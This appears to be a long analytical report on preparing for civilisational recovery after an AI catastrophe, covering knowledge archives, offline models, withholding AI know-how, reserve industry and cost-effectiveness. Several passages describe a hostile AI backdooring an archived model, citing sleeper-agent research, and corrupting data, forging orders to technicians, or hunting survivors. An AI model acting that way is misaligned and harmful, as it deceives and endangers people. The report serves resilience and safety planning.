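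Survivors making penicillin would need a lot of mould broth. The Oxford team used about 2,000 litres to treat one patient with a serious infection. Their first patient, a policeman called Albert Alexander, began to recover in 1941 but died when the penicillin ran out. Yields rose after American researchers found a better strain on a mouldy melon and fed it a by-product of corn processing. A freeze-dried sample of a productive strain might therefore help survivors more than additional books. A town of 10,000 might be able to spare the labour and make the ether and acid needed to extract the penicillin, but a group of a hundred probably could not.

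### Recovery drills

Watching people try to use an archive can reveal its gaps. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that collapsed later that year, said it would like to see "civilizational recovery drills", in which people rebuild an important industrial technology with only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. One proposal to the fund was to bury 10,000 containers of simple machines, books and instructions around the world. Volunteers with different skills would first test a prototype in simulated catastrophes, and the designers would keep improving it until at least 10 percent of the attempts succeeded. Hanson suggests isolating people near a refuge for long periods to see whether they can return to a simple, sustainable life. He would also rotate residents into the refuge from a protected region where people still lived that way, so that their skills stayed fresh.

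Nobody seems to have run a full drill with an offline archive. The closest attempt is probably the Toaster Project, in which the British designer Thomas Thwaites set out around 2009 to make an electric toaster from raw materials. A modern metallurgy textbook didn't help him smelt iron in a back garden, so he turned to a 16th-century one. His first iron was too brittle to use, and he used a microwave oven to make it workable. The toaster cost him £1,187.54 and worked for about five seconds.

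This was one man's art project, and he cheated often. Still, it supports Hanson's point that instructions have to match the equipment people have, and it suggests that an archive should include old manuals as well as new ones. A better test would give two untrained groups identical workshops, give only one group the archive, and compare what each had made after a year.

### Language models on a laptop

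Some people already keep a language model as a backup for civilisation. In *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes the models on his USB stick as "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". Once downloaded, they work without an internet connection.

Unlike a library, a model can answer questions asked in the user's own words and language. A survivor who does not know the word "flux" can describe lumps in the molten iron and ask what to do about them. Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet* makes this case for emergency workers, who often face questions they did not prepare for.

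Running a language model offline takes only modest hardware. Daily.dev's *How to run an LLM on your laptop* gives a rule of thumb of one gigabyte of memory per billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Gizmodo's *CrankGPT Is a Hand-Powered Chatbot to Guide You Through the Post-Apocalypse* describes a box with 8 gigabytes of memory, no battery and a 20-watt hand crank. But the box runs only while someone turns the crank, and few laptops or memory sticks would still work after a few decades.

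An 8-gigabyte model leaves out a great deal. Models of this size invent things more obviously than the large online ones, according to daily.dev, and survivors would have difficulty catching an invented dose or a wrong acid. The largest downloadable models make fewer mistakes but need much more memory than a laptop has. It is safer to have the model find passages in a stored text and people read them. *SimpleWikiSearch Indexes* provides search files for a June 2026 copy of Wikipedia, about 22 gigabytes for keyword search and 19 for search by meaning. The keyword search needs no language model.

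After an AI catastrophe, people might also suspect that an archived language model had been sabotaged. A hostile superintelligence could hardly fit inside an 8-gigabyte file, but it could have altered the file or the training data so that the model gave good advice on everything except, say, radio or explosives. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can write sound code until a particular year appears in its instructions, and then insert security flaws. Readers can check a suspicious paragraph in a book against another book, but nobody can yet inspect a model's billions of parameters and be sure what it will produce. A model from before AI systems became capable of such sabotage would be easier to trust, though it would also make more mistakes.

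### Could an AI find or corrupt the copies?

An archive is much easier to hide than the people who would use it. A box of books needs no air, food or power, so it gives off no heat or exhaust. To find one, an AI would have to rely mainly on records, and the records of the famous archives are public. These include the vaults on Svalbard, where one attack on the islands could destroy both the film and the seeds stored there.

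Ordinary copies are safer because there are so many. Swissinfo's *Swiss technology foils Russian censorship* describes how Russians rushed to download Wikipedia in 2022 when they feared their government would ban it. Suppose 1,000 copies exist and an AI has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, about ten copies should survive, and the chance of losing all of them is roughly 1 in 23,000. As with shelters, this calculation would not hold if a shared record led the AI to many of them. File-sharing networks reveal the internet addresses of people who download from them, and companies that sell ready-made offline libraries, such as the Prepper Disk that 404 Media has covered, have lists of customers. A memory card that a friend copied by hand would not appear in either kind of record.

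Corrupting the archives might be easier than destroying them, if the AI began early. It could change a few numbers in an online source and wait for people to save the page. AI already introduces errors by accident. 404 Media reported in March 2026 that AI translations were adding invented material to Wikipedia articles. Older copies avoid this problem, and Kiwix notes that people still share ones from December 2021 and May 2022, before ChatGPT's release. File-sharing software checks each piece of a download against a mathematical fingerprint, so an AI could not easily tamper with those copies in transit. But it could publish an altered version with new fingerprints to match. People could detect the substitution by checking the files against a printed copy of the original fingerprints.

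Once a copy is offline, an AI can alter it only if someone connects it to an infected machine. Copies on glass, film or paper avoid this risk because no computer can rewrite them. Paper copies from several publishers and dates would be cheap protection for pages where a wrong number could kill someone, such as those with doses or chemical recipes.

Survivors have to know the archive exists, and this is the hardest condition to reconcile with secrecy. If only one keeper knows where a hidden vault is, it is lost if the keeper dies, and a signpost would guide robots as well as people. Putting ordinary-looking books in schools, clinics and farmhouses mostly avoids this conflict, since survivors would look there anyway and an AI would have to search every building.

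## Should a recovery archive leave out how to build advanced AI?

Books that survivors can easily find would also be available to anyone who wanted to build advanced AI again. The argument for leaving out how to build it is that an archive should not give survivors of an AI catastrophe the means to repeat it. Hardly anyone seems to have studied this question directly. The closest evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb and from experiments that removed dangerous material from the text used to train AI models.

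### What a delay would be worth

Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* argues that people can abandon a bad technology without forgetting it. One of its examples is a rocket driven by nuclear explosions, which physicists spent years designing. But people abandon such technologies because they have no use for them, and AI is very useful. A few generations after the catastrophe, people would have only stories of it to weigh against AI's benefits.

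Without instructions, survivors would take longer to rebuild advanced AI, and they could use the time to learn how to control it. It took nearly 80 years to get from the first electronic computers in the 1940s to ChatGPT in 2022. A rebuilt society might need only a few decades, because it would know that advanced AI was possible.

A delay is also risky if other dangers remain. Suppose, for illustration, that the rebuilt society has a 0.2 percent chance of another collapse each year. Over 50 years, that comes to 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5 percent. If AI would have removed those other dangers, and the two kinds of disaster were equally bad, a 50-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than about 9.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The real threshold is probably lower, since people can recover from a collapse but perhaps not from a loss of control.

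The effect of omitting instructions for building advanced AI depends on who is left. If humans defeated the AI, thousands of AI engineers would still be alive, and the omission would do almost nothing. If only a few hundred people survived, it might matter, but not until their descendants could make computers, perhaps centuries later. Omitting the instructions makes most sense if an AI rules the world and tolerates survivors only as long as they don't build a rival.

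### What else would go missing

Much of the mathematics behind AI has other uses. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting each of its parameters, w, by a small step that reduces the network's error, L:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described this method in 1847 for use in astronomy. An archive would be of little use for rebuilding industry without calculus, statistics and matrices, which already include most of the basic theory behind AI. The archive's compilers could still leave out the designs of particular networks, the instructions for training them and the methods for making chips.

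Survivors would also need to know what went wrong. For example, they might have to recognise servers that could hold dormant copies of the AI. Explaining this would reveal little about how to train an AI.

Leaving out how to build advanced AI works only if survivors can't find that knowledge elsewhere. They might still have GitHub's code archive on Svalbard, offline copies of Wikipedia and some working AI chips. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Survivors who found such a model and working chips could run it without knowing how to train one.

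They might also be the only people who understood what they had. If every archive left AI out, their neighbours could not check what they were doing or explain the danger.

A visible gap in an archive can also attract attention to what is missing. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) recounts that the government lost and that the case in effect confirmed some of the writer's guesses. A student working for a civil liberties group then found a detailed report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake.

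### Why copying the atomic bomb took years

Written instructions may matter less than they seem to. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense. People could still build them, but much of the work would be like inventing them again.

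The evidence comes from history and from interviews with weapons designers. In 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. The first plan for Los Alamos had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

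In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and description of the bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain could call on more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos and still needed five years to build a bomb. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad but had no final bomb design by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people. One American designer tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook.

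These delays overstate how hard the design was, because most of the countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi add other reasons for caution: later builders know that a bomb is possible, they can learn some of the skills in other industries such as nuclear power, and a crude bomb might need much less work.

Designing a weapon on paper is also easier than building one that works. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an experiment in which Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified material. They produced a credible design, but nobody built it.

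Making advanced chips and running a large training project both take a lot of tacit knowledge, so survivors could not do either quickly from a manual alone. But a finished AI model is a file that anyone with suitable equipment can copy perfectly. Guarding or destroying the surviving models and chips would therefore probably delay AI more than censoring books would. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise consider control of uranium and plutonium essential to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

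In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that lasting disarmament means unravelling a system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. By that reasoning, the survivors' laws and attitudes about AI might matter more than what their archive left out.

### Experiments on removing knowledge from AI

Experiments on AI models give a rough idea of how cleanly one can remove a subject, and they are directly relevant if the archive includes an offline language model.

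In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use an answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. In the same way, a single surviving textbook might supply what an archive left out.

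In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing documents had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute about 30-fold, while removing words and phrases had the same effect as cutting it more than 7,000-fold. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing words and phrases also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

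The Chinese company Moonshot had less success in limiting a model's hacking ability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reports that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so most of the improvement remained.

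Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. The ability came from broad training in programming, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks. The company was also improving an existing model, whereas the other two teams had filtered their training text from the start.

Building AI is probably more like hacking than like medicine. It depends heavily on mathematics and programming that people need for other purposes, so survivors who knew both could work out much of the rest. Unlike the models in these tests, they could also spend years experimenting.

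### Keeping safety research alive

A 2022 proposal would preserve alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, in case a collapse comes before anyone has built dangerous AI. Such a collapse might stop work on more powerful systems for decades or centuries, while alignment theorists continued to make progress.

People around the world would receive small grants to store "alignment backup kits" in safe places. Some kits would hold only existing research, and others would let people add to it long after the collapse. The planners would also list the researchers to save first and give them instructions for reaching a haven and, ideally, someone to drive them there. The havens would be away from large cities, in places where farming or fishing produced enough surplus food for some residents to spend much of their time on research. Some people would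 live there before the collapse, and strict rules would limit who could join later, so that newcomers did not use up the food.

The proposal's author described it as a shallow first look and offered money only for the early stages. It would need changes to work after an AI catastrophe. A list of the people who best understood AI, with directions to their havens, would greatly help an AI find possible rivals. Much alignment research also now consists of experiments on AI models, so a haven without large computers could continue only the mathematical and philosophical work.

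Safety research can be only partly separated from knowledge of how to build AI. Arguments about why a system might resist being switched off, records of past incidents and proposals for laws reveal little about how to build one, but experimental papers reveal much more. In *Deep Ignorance*, a safety paper, O'Brien and colleagues give the size of their models, the amount of training text and the order of training, and they released their data and code. Safety researchers also helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots much more useful as products.

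An editor could black out the technical settings, but then readers could not repeat the experiments. If the results for medicine also apply here, blacking out passages would still do less damage than removing whole papers.

### Options between including and omitting

The easiest compromise is to include a warning that describes the catastrophe and the signs that came before it, but not how to build the AI. Each archive's compilers could decide this for themselves, and it would barely hinder recovery. But readers would also learn from the warning that advanced AI is possible. After Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb worked, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority. After several generations, a bare warning might also sound like a myth, so the compilers should include dates, photographs and witness accounts.

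Staged release would keep the AI volumes closed until survivors reached a milestone, such as a stable government. The compilers would choose the milestone, but whoever held the volumes later would decide whether survivors had met it. Storing the volumes on glass that only a computer can decode would partly enforce this rule, though survivors could own a computer and still lack good judgement. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that AI companies could give only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge. Staged release would hinder recovery early on, because people trying to clear out the remains of an AI would need expert knowledge before they had a stable government.

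Leaving out how to make advanced chips, but keeping the theory, might delay advanced AI the longest. The few companies that can make such chips share in this decision, and they already keep many details secret. What survivors would lose depends on which chips the archive leaves out. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. Instructions for chips from the 1970s and 1980s would be enough for telephone exchanges, pumps and early medical scanners, but survivors would go without modern weather forecasts and much computer-aided drug research. Leaving out the instructions also wouldn't stop people from using advanced chips that survived the catastrophe.

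Several groups could also share custody. The compilers would encrypt the AI volumes and split the key with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If they wanted any three groups to be able to open the volumes together, they would hide the key, s, in a curve:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

They would choose a and b at random and give each group one point on the curve. Any three points are enough to work out s, but two reveal nothing about it if the right kind of arithmetic is used.

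Suppose there are five groups, each with a 50 percent chance of keeping its share through the collapse and a 10 percent chance of being willing to misuse it. Both figures are invented, and the table treats the groups as independent.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that enough shares survive | Chance that enough groups would misuse them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.05% |

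The groups would decide together when to open the volumes, although the founders would have chosen the groups. If too many shares were lost, survivors could never read the volumes, even if recovery turned out to need something in them. The groups would also have to find one another, which could take years after a collapse. Anyone who found an ordinary AI textbook in a ruined library could read it without the groups' permission.

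## Industry kept off the network and people trained to run it

A complete library is of little use to survivors who have nothing to build with. Reserve industry would give them machine tools, generators, pumps, radios, spare transformers and small chemical plants that work without networked control, along with crews who practise running them. Power companies, hospitals and ports have had to work by hand after cyberattacks, which provides some evidence of how well manual operation works. But those breakdowns lasted weeks or months at most, and factories elsewhere kept working.

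### Stores, working plants and workshops

The simplest reserve is equipment in a warehouse. A town could start a stored pump or generator within hours, but fuel runs out and rubber seals harden. A working plant with manual controls avoids some of these problems because people use it every day. In such a waterworks, computers would normally run the pumps, but the staff could also read the gauges and turn the valves themselves. The most ambitious option is a self-reproducing workshop, whose furnace, lathe and other tools can make most of the parts for a second one.

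| | In a week | In a year | In a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reserve | water, radio contact and a hospital's power | less and less, as fuel and spares run out | little, apart from hand tools |
| Working plant with manual controls | most of its normal service | reduced service, if supplies still arrive | nothing, unless somebody makes new parts |
| Self-reproducing workshop | almost nothing | repairs and simple spare parts | tools for other towns |

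These are rough judgements, because nobody seems to have run any of the three for ten years without outside supplies. The three would work better together. For example, a town can disinfect its drinking water with bleach made by passing an electric current through salt water, using equipment that fits in a shed. The electrodes usually have a coating of rare metals that wears off after several years. A workshop could rebuild the tank and wiring but not the coating, so the town would need to store spare electrodes.

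### Restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour of one another. According to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), the hackers had begun preparing as early as May 2014, and they opened the breakers, the switches that cut off the current, at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power.

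The hackers used stolen passwords and remote-control software. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the attack to the Russian state and describes how the hackers tried to delay repairs by wiping computers, scheduling backup power supplies to switch off, and disabling devices that connected substations to the control rooms. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), they also made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report the blackout.

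Power returned within hours. According to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, staff had to go to the substations and restore them by hand, and the control centre switched from automatic to manual mode. Two months later the companies were still running with limited controls. SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack's effect on the national grid as low because it was brief and affected only a small share of customers.

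Manual control worked because the breakers and transformers were undamaged and the companies had people who knew how to operate them. If an AI had burned out the transformers, those people could have restored little of the power.

Restarting a whole grid from nothing is harder. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. Operators must start with a station that can start alone, often a hydroelectric dam, and use its power to start a larger one. They then reconnect customers a few at a time, because generators shut down automatically if supply and demand differ too much. Portugal did this after the blackout of 28 April 2025, starting from one dam and one gas-fired station. Its transmission network was running again about 13 hours later, but the equipment was intact and nobody was attacking it.

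DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a harder case in November 2018 on Plum Island, off New York. Engineers had to restart an isolated grid while another team kept hacking it, so they could not assume their screens were accurate. This is closer to what crews would face after an AI attack, although the attackers were people and the grid was small.

### Hospitals and ports that went back to paper

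Ireland's public health service shut down all its computer systems after a ransomware attack in May 2021. Staff kept emergency care going on paper for four months, at much less than normal capacity. They wrote notes by hand and carried test results around hospitals, and many patients had their appointments cancelled. The criminals handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service took until September to restore all its servers.

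The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to the NotPetya malware in June 2017. It kept moving containers using paper and personal phones while its staff rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. This recovery depended partly on luck. The malware had destroyed every copy of the data that controlled access to the company's network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. Deliberately keeping a copy offline would have been safer. Maersk could also buy new computers from factories that the attack had not touched, whereas survivors of a global catastrophe might have nowhere to buy them.

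### How many spare transformers would be enough

Transformers show how far a reserve is from being self-sustaining. A transformer changes voltage using copper coils around a steel core, usually in a tank of oil, and needs no software. Large ones connect power stations and substations to high-voltage lines, and small distribution transformers serve streets and houses.

Making a large transformer takes several industries. A steel mill rolls steel into sheets and heats them so that their crystals line up, which reduces the energy lost in the transformer's core. Only one company makes this steel in the United States. The transformer factory cuts and stacks the sheets, winds the copper, insulates it with paper, dries everything in a vacuum and fills the tank with refined oil.

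Before the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers waited 7 to 14 months for a large transformer, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026). The wait is now over two years in most major markets, and three to four for some specialised units. Power Magazine cites a mid-2025 survey that found average waits of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 for those that connect power stations to the grid. These waits are longer than the 12 to 24 months that Moersdorf and colleagues allow for replacing transformers after a disaster.

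The number of spares a region needs before it can make its own is roughly

S = f × N × T

where N is the number of transformers in use, f is the share that fail each year and T is the number of years until local production starts. Suppose a region has 1,000 large transformers and 1 percent fail each year (both invented figures). In normal times it has to cover only the two and a half years until an order arrives. About 25 would fail in that time, and a stock of 35 would be enough with about 98 percent probability. If survivors needed ten years to build a factory, they would need about 100 spares, plus some margin for bad luck.

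That assumes any spare can replace any transformer. According to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design. At that rate, the region's 1,000 transformers would have about 770 designs, and in the worst case the region would need a spare for each. The largest weigh about 400 tons, so moving one across a damaged country might be as hard as finding it. The US Department of Energy, where Pereira works, is funding more flexible designs, which would let a small reserve cover many more transformers.

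Existing reserves of grid equipment are modest. The Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* finds that industry stockpiles generally hold specific parts for large utilities and largely leave out cooperatives and public power companies. Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new North American production capacity since 2023, but many of them depend on imported materials. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Reliability* lists strategic reserves of large transformers among the department's aims.

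Small transformers are a more hopeful case. Offutt (2026), in *Electricity Distribution Transformers*, a report for the US Congress, counts 60 to 80 million in service and 34 manufacturers, though orders still take about two years. The report also describes a "virtual reserve" policy, in which the government sets a purchasing target and buys whatever other customers do not. After a catastrophe that killed many people, survivors could also take transformers from empty streets, but they would have to match them carefully because there are more than 80,000 configurations. Workshops in India and Pakistan already rewind burnt-out transformers by hand.

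A factory alone would not make the region self-sufficient, because it would need steel, copper, paper and oil. If each core used 50 tonnes of steel, ten transformers a year would need 500 tonnes, which a modern mill can make in a few days. Such an industry makes sense only with many millions of customers, and stored supplies cannot replace it. A smaller population would have to accept worse transformers, like those engineers built from ordinary iron in the 1880s. These waste more energy, but a town with a forge and copper wire could make them.

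The hardest parts of this supply chain to take off the network are outside the transformer. Steel mills use computers to control sheet thickness, and these can run offline only while somebody can repair them. Substations use digital relays to cut the current when there is a fault, though older relays do the same job with magnets and springs. A large grid also needs communication between distant sites. Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in guidance written with international partners, acknowledges that operators with distant sites may have to use a phone company's lines, and tells them to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything. Survivors could instead split the grid into small areas around single power stations, which adjust their own output as demand changes, but they could then no longer send power to an area whose station had failed.

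### Workshops that can copy themselves

In the 1980s the American writer David Gingery published a series of books on building a metal workshop from scrap. Readers melt aluminium in a charcoal furnace, cast the parts of a lathe, and use the lathe to help make a milling machine and other tools. Hobbyists have followed the instructions successfully, but they still buy motors, bolts and drill bits.

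Open Source Ecology, a more ambitious project based in Missouri, set out to publish free designs for 50 machines that a small community would need, including a tractor, a brick press and an induction furnace. By 2014 it had built prototypes of 12. It had volunteers, donations and hardware shops to draw on, so survivors should not expect to build them faster.

A workshop does not have to make everything itself if the missing parts are small. The number of copies that a stock of bought parts allows is

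n = V / ((1 − c) × M)

Here V is the weight of the stored parts, M is the weight of one workshop and c is the share of that weight a workshop can make. In an invented example, a two-tonne workshop that can make 95 percent of its own weight needs 100 kilograms of stored parts per copy, so one tonne of bearings, motors and cutting tools would be enough for ten more workshops. Storing these parts looks like a much better use of space than storing 400-ton transformers, although the workshops could not make anything as complicated as a modern grid needs.

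### Government plans for manual operation

Some governments now ask companies to prepare to run without networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) advises operators of essential services to be able to keep working for three months with their vital systems cut off from all other networks. It also advises them to keep tested offline backups and store spare equipment within quick reach. The agency expects staff would have to do by hand most tasks that normally run automatically between the isolated systems and other networks.

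The United States followed in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to prepare for weeks to months of isolation. It also wants them to assume that phone and internet connections will be unreliable and that intruders already have some access to their control systems. CISA has begun trial assessments, but layoffs have hit the regional offices that would do much of this work. The scheme is voluntary, but regulators and courts may still hold companies to it after an incident, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

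These plans are for a war or a major cyberattack, after which suppliers would recover. Three months is about a tenth of the current wait for a large transformer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that even in a shorter crisis, operators would compete for the same engineers, fuel and chemicals.

### How attackers get across an air gap

Operators can keep a plant off the network only if they know everything it is connected to. On 29 December 2025 hackers stopped a steam turbine at a Polish plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm, whose network the hackers broke into from the internet. There they found a router connected to a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Through that network they reached a device at the heating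 plant that still had its default password.

The plant's staff first blamed a contractor's mistake. They then wiped the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the hackers were still inside, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska found that private networks with the same weakness were common in Poland. Other attacks that day hit renewable energy sites, which kept generating although the grid operator could no longer see or control them, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

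A complete air gap can fail too. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a memory stick. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated operators will depend more on such devices, and that the machines that scan those devices for malware may stop receiving updates. Isolated systems also miss ordinary security fixes, so their operators would have to choose between leaving known flaws in place and installing an update that an AI might have altered.

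The best protection against tampering is equipment with no software to update, such as mechanical relays, hand valves and old diesel engines. Anything with a programmable chip should go into storage before AI systems can compromise its manufacturer. Nobody knows when that will be, so buying early is safer. People are harder to secure than equipment, because a technician fooled by a forged order can connect a sealed plant to the network in a minute, and an AI might be very good at forging such orders.

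### Keeping crews in practice

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, switched to manual work after a ransomware attack in March 2019. At some plants, retired employees who remembered the old methods came back to help. That will stop being possible as those people die. If a trained crew loses 10 percent of its remaining members each year and nobody replaces them, about 35 percent are left after a decade.

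Skills also fade in people who stay. Studies of resuscitation training usually find that people perform noticeably worse within three to six months after training. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s. It resumed in 2015, partly because of fears that cyberattacks could disable satellite navigation, and was able to do so because some instructors still knew how to navigate that way.

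CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends routine testing of manual operation. The Australian guidance adds that operators should isolate all their vital systems at once, because testing them one by one can miss dependencies between them. A waterworks that ran by hand for one shift a month would find its stuck valves and keep its staff in practice. It would also have to pay for extra staff it rarely needed, an expense that companies automated to avoid. Workshop staff would probably get their best practice from ordinary business, such as repairing local farm machinery.

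### Where a reserve would help after loss of control

Manual controls would be useful even in a contained incident, when engineers need a few weeks to remove an AI from a power company's computers. They would matter most if humans defeated the AI but could not rule out dormant copies. One certain defence is to leave the networks off indefinitely and restore only the power. Gruetzemacher expects people to be very tempted to reconnect the networks. People could resist reconnecting them for longer if their power stations, pumps and workshops ran well without a network.

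If the AI failed after killing most people, survivors would get more from small workshops and salvaged parts than from large plants they could not staff. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery only has to restore enough capacity for a viable human future, not reproduce today's technology. By that standard, iron-core transformers and hand-operated pumps would count as a success.

Reserve industry would help much less against an AI that was still active. Power stations and steelworks are large, give off heat and appear on maps, so an AI that wanted to prevent a recovery could find and destroy them first. If it tolerated survivors only while they were harmless, a working factory might lead it to stop tolerating them. Lathes and hand pumps spread across thousands of villages would be harder to eliminate.

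## Is recovery preparedness worth its cost compared with prevention?

Money spent on shelters, knowledge archives and reserve industry could instead fund work that makes loss of control less likely. Which use does more good depends on several probabilities that nobody knows well, and on how much weight we give future generations. Even rough calculations help show which disagreements change the answer.

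### A model with four probabilities

Splitting the second of Beckstead's three conditions for a refuge, survival, into two parts gives a simple model of the benefit:

B = p × i × s × d

Here p is the probability that loss of control happens and brings a catastrophe, i that the catastrophe is intermediate, s that the refuge survives it, and d that the refuge then determines whether humanity recovers. The probabilities i, s and d are each conditional on the earlier events. B is how much the refuge lowers the chance of a permanent loss.

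If all four are 10 percent, B is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. Suppose the same money could pay for a prevention programme that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. That gain of 0.1 percentage points is ten times B. But if i and s are both 50 percent, B rises to 0.25 percent and the refuge does two and a half times as much good as the prevention programme.

| | i | s | d | Gain from the refuge | Gain from prevention |
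|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic case | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Optimistic case | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

The size of the AI risk doesn't affect this ranking, because both gains are proportional to p. The refuge ranks higher if i × s × d is larger than the fraction of the risk that prevention would remove, here 1 percent. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree about whether to build a refuge or fund prevention, though the more worried one should spend more on either.

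A planner who can't decide between the two cases can average them. The refuge removes 0.1 percent of the risk in the pessimistic case and 2.5 percent in the optimistic one. At these prices, the average must reach 1 percent to justify the refuge, which happens only if the planner gives the optimistic case a weight of at least 37.5 percent.

The comparison favours prevention by assuming that every catastrophe averted would have been a permanent loss, when humanity might have recovered from some of them. But it leaves out a much larger advantage of prevention, which could save billions of people alive now, while a refuge saves a few hundred.

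The only evidence for p is surveys and expert judgement, and there is very little evidence for i. RAND's work suggests that killing everyone would be hard, but it doesn't estimate how often an AI would fail or stop before it had finished. Submarine patrols and Cold War bunkers provide evidence about how long people can stay shut in, which is part of s, but nobody has tested whether people in shelters could hide from an AI. The value of d rests on arguments about who else would survive. The evidence for prevention is also weak, since nobody has measured how much risk a given sum removes.

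### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

The closest published comparison is between research on AI safety and research on foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein from gas-eating bacteria (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*). These foods are meant for a nuclear winter and for smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10 percent. The paper does not count AI among the disasters in which the foods would help.

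The method is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, then calculates how much long-term good a dollar does in each field. It repeats this 32,000 times, which gives a spread of answers. One version uses a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses the judgement of co-author Anders Sandberg.

| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
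|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years that the preparation stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | about 0.6% | about 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share lost after a 10% fall in food production | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's long-term harm that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |

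The average inputs imply a risk of just over 5 percent that AI destroys humanity's potential within a century. The model assumes that about 500 safety researchers, each costing $6 million over a career, will be working by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their total work would avert another 3 percent of the bad outcomes.

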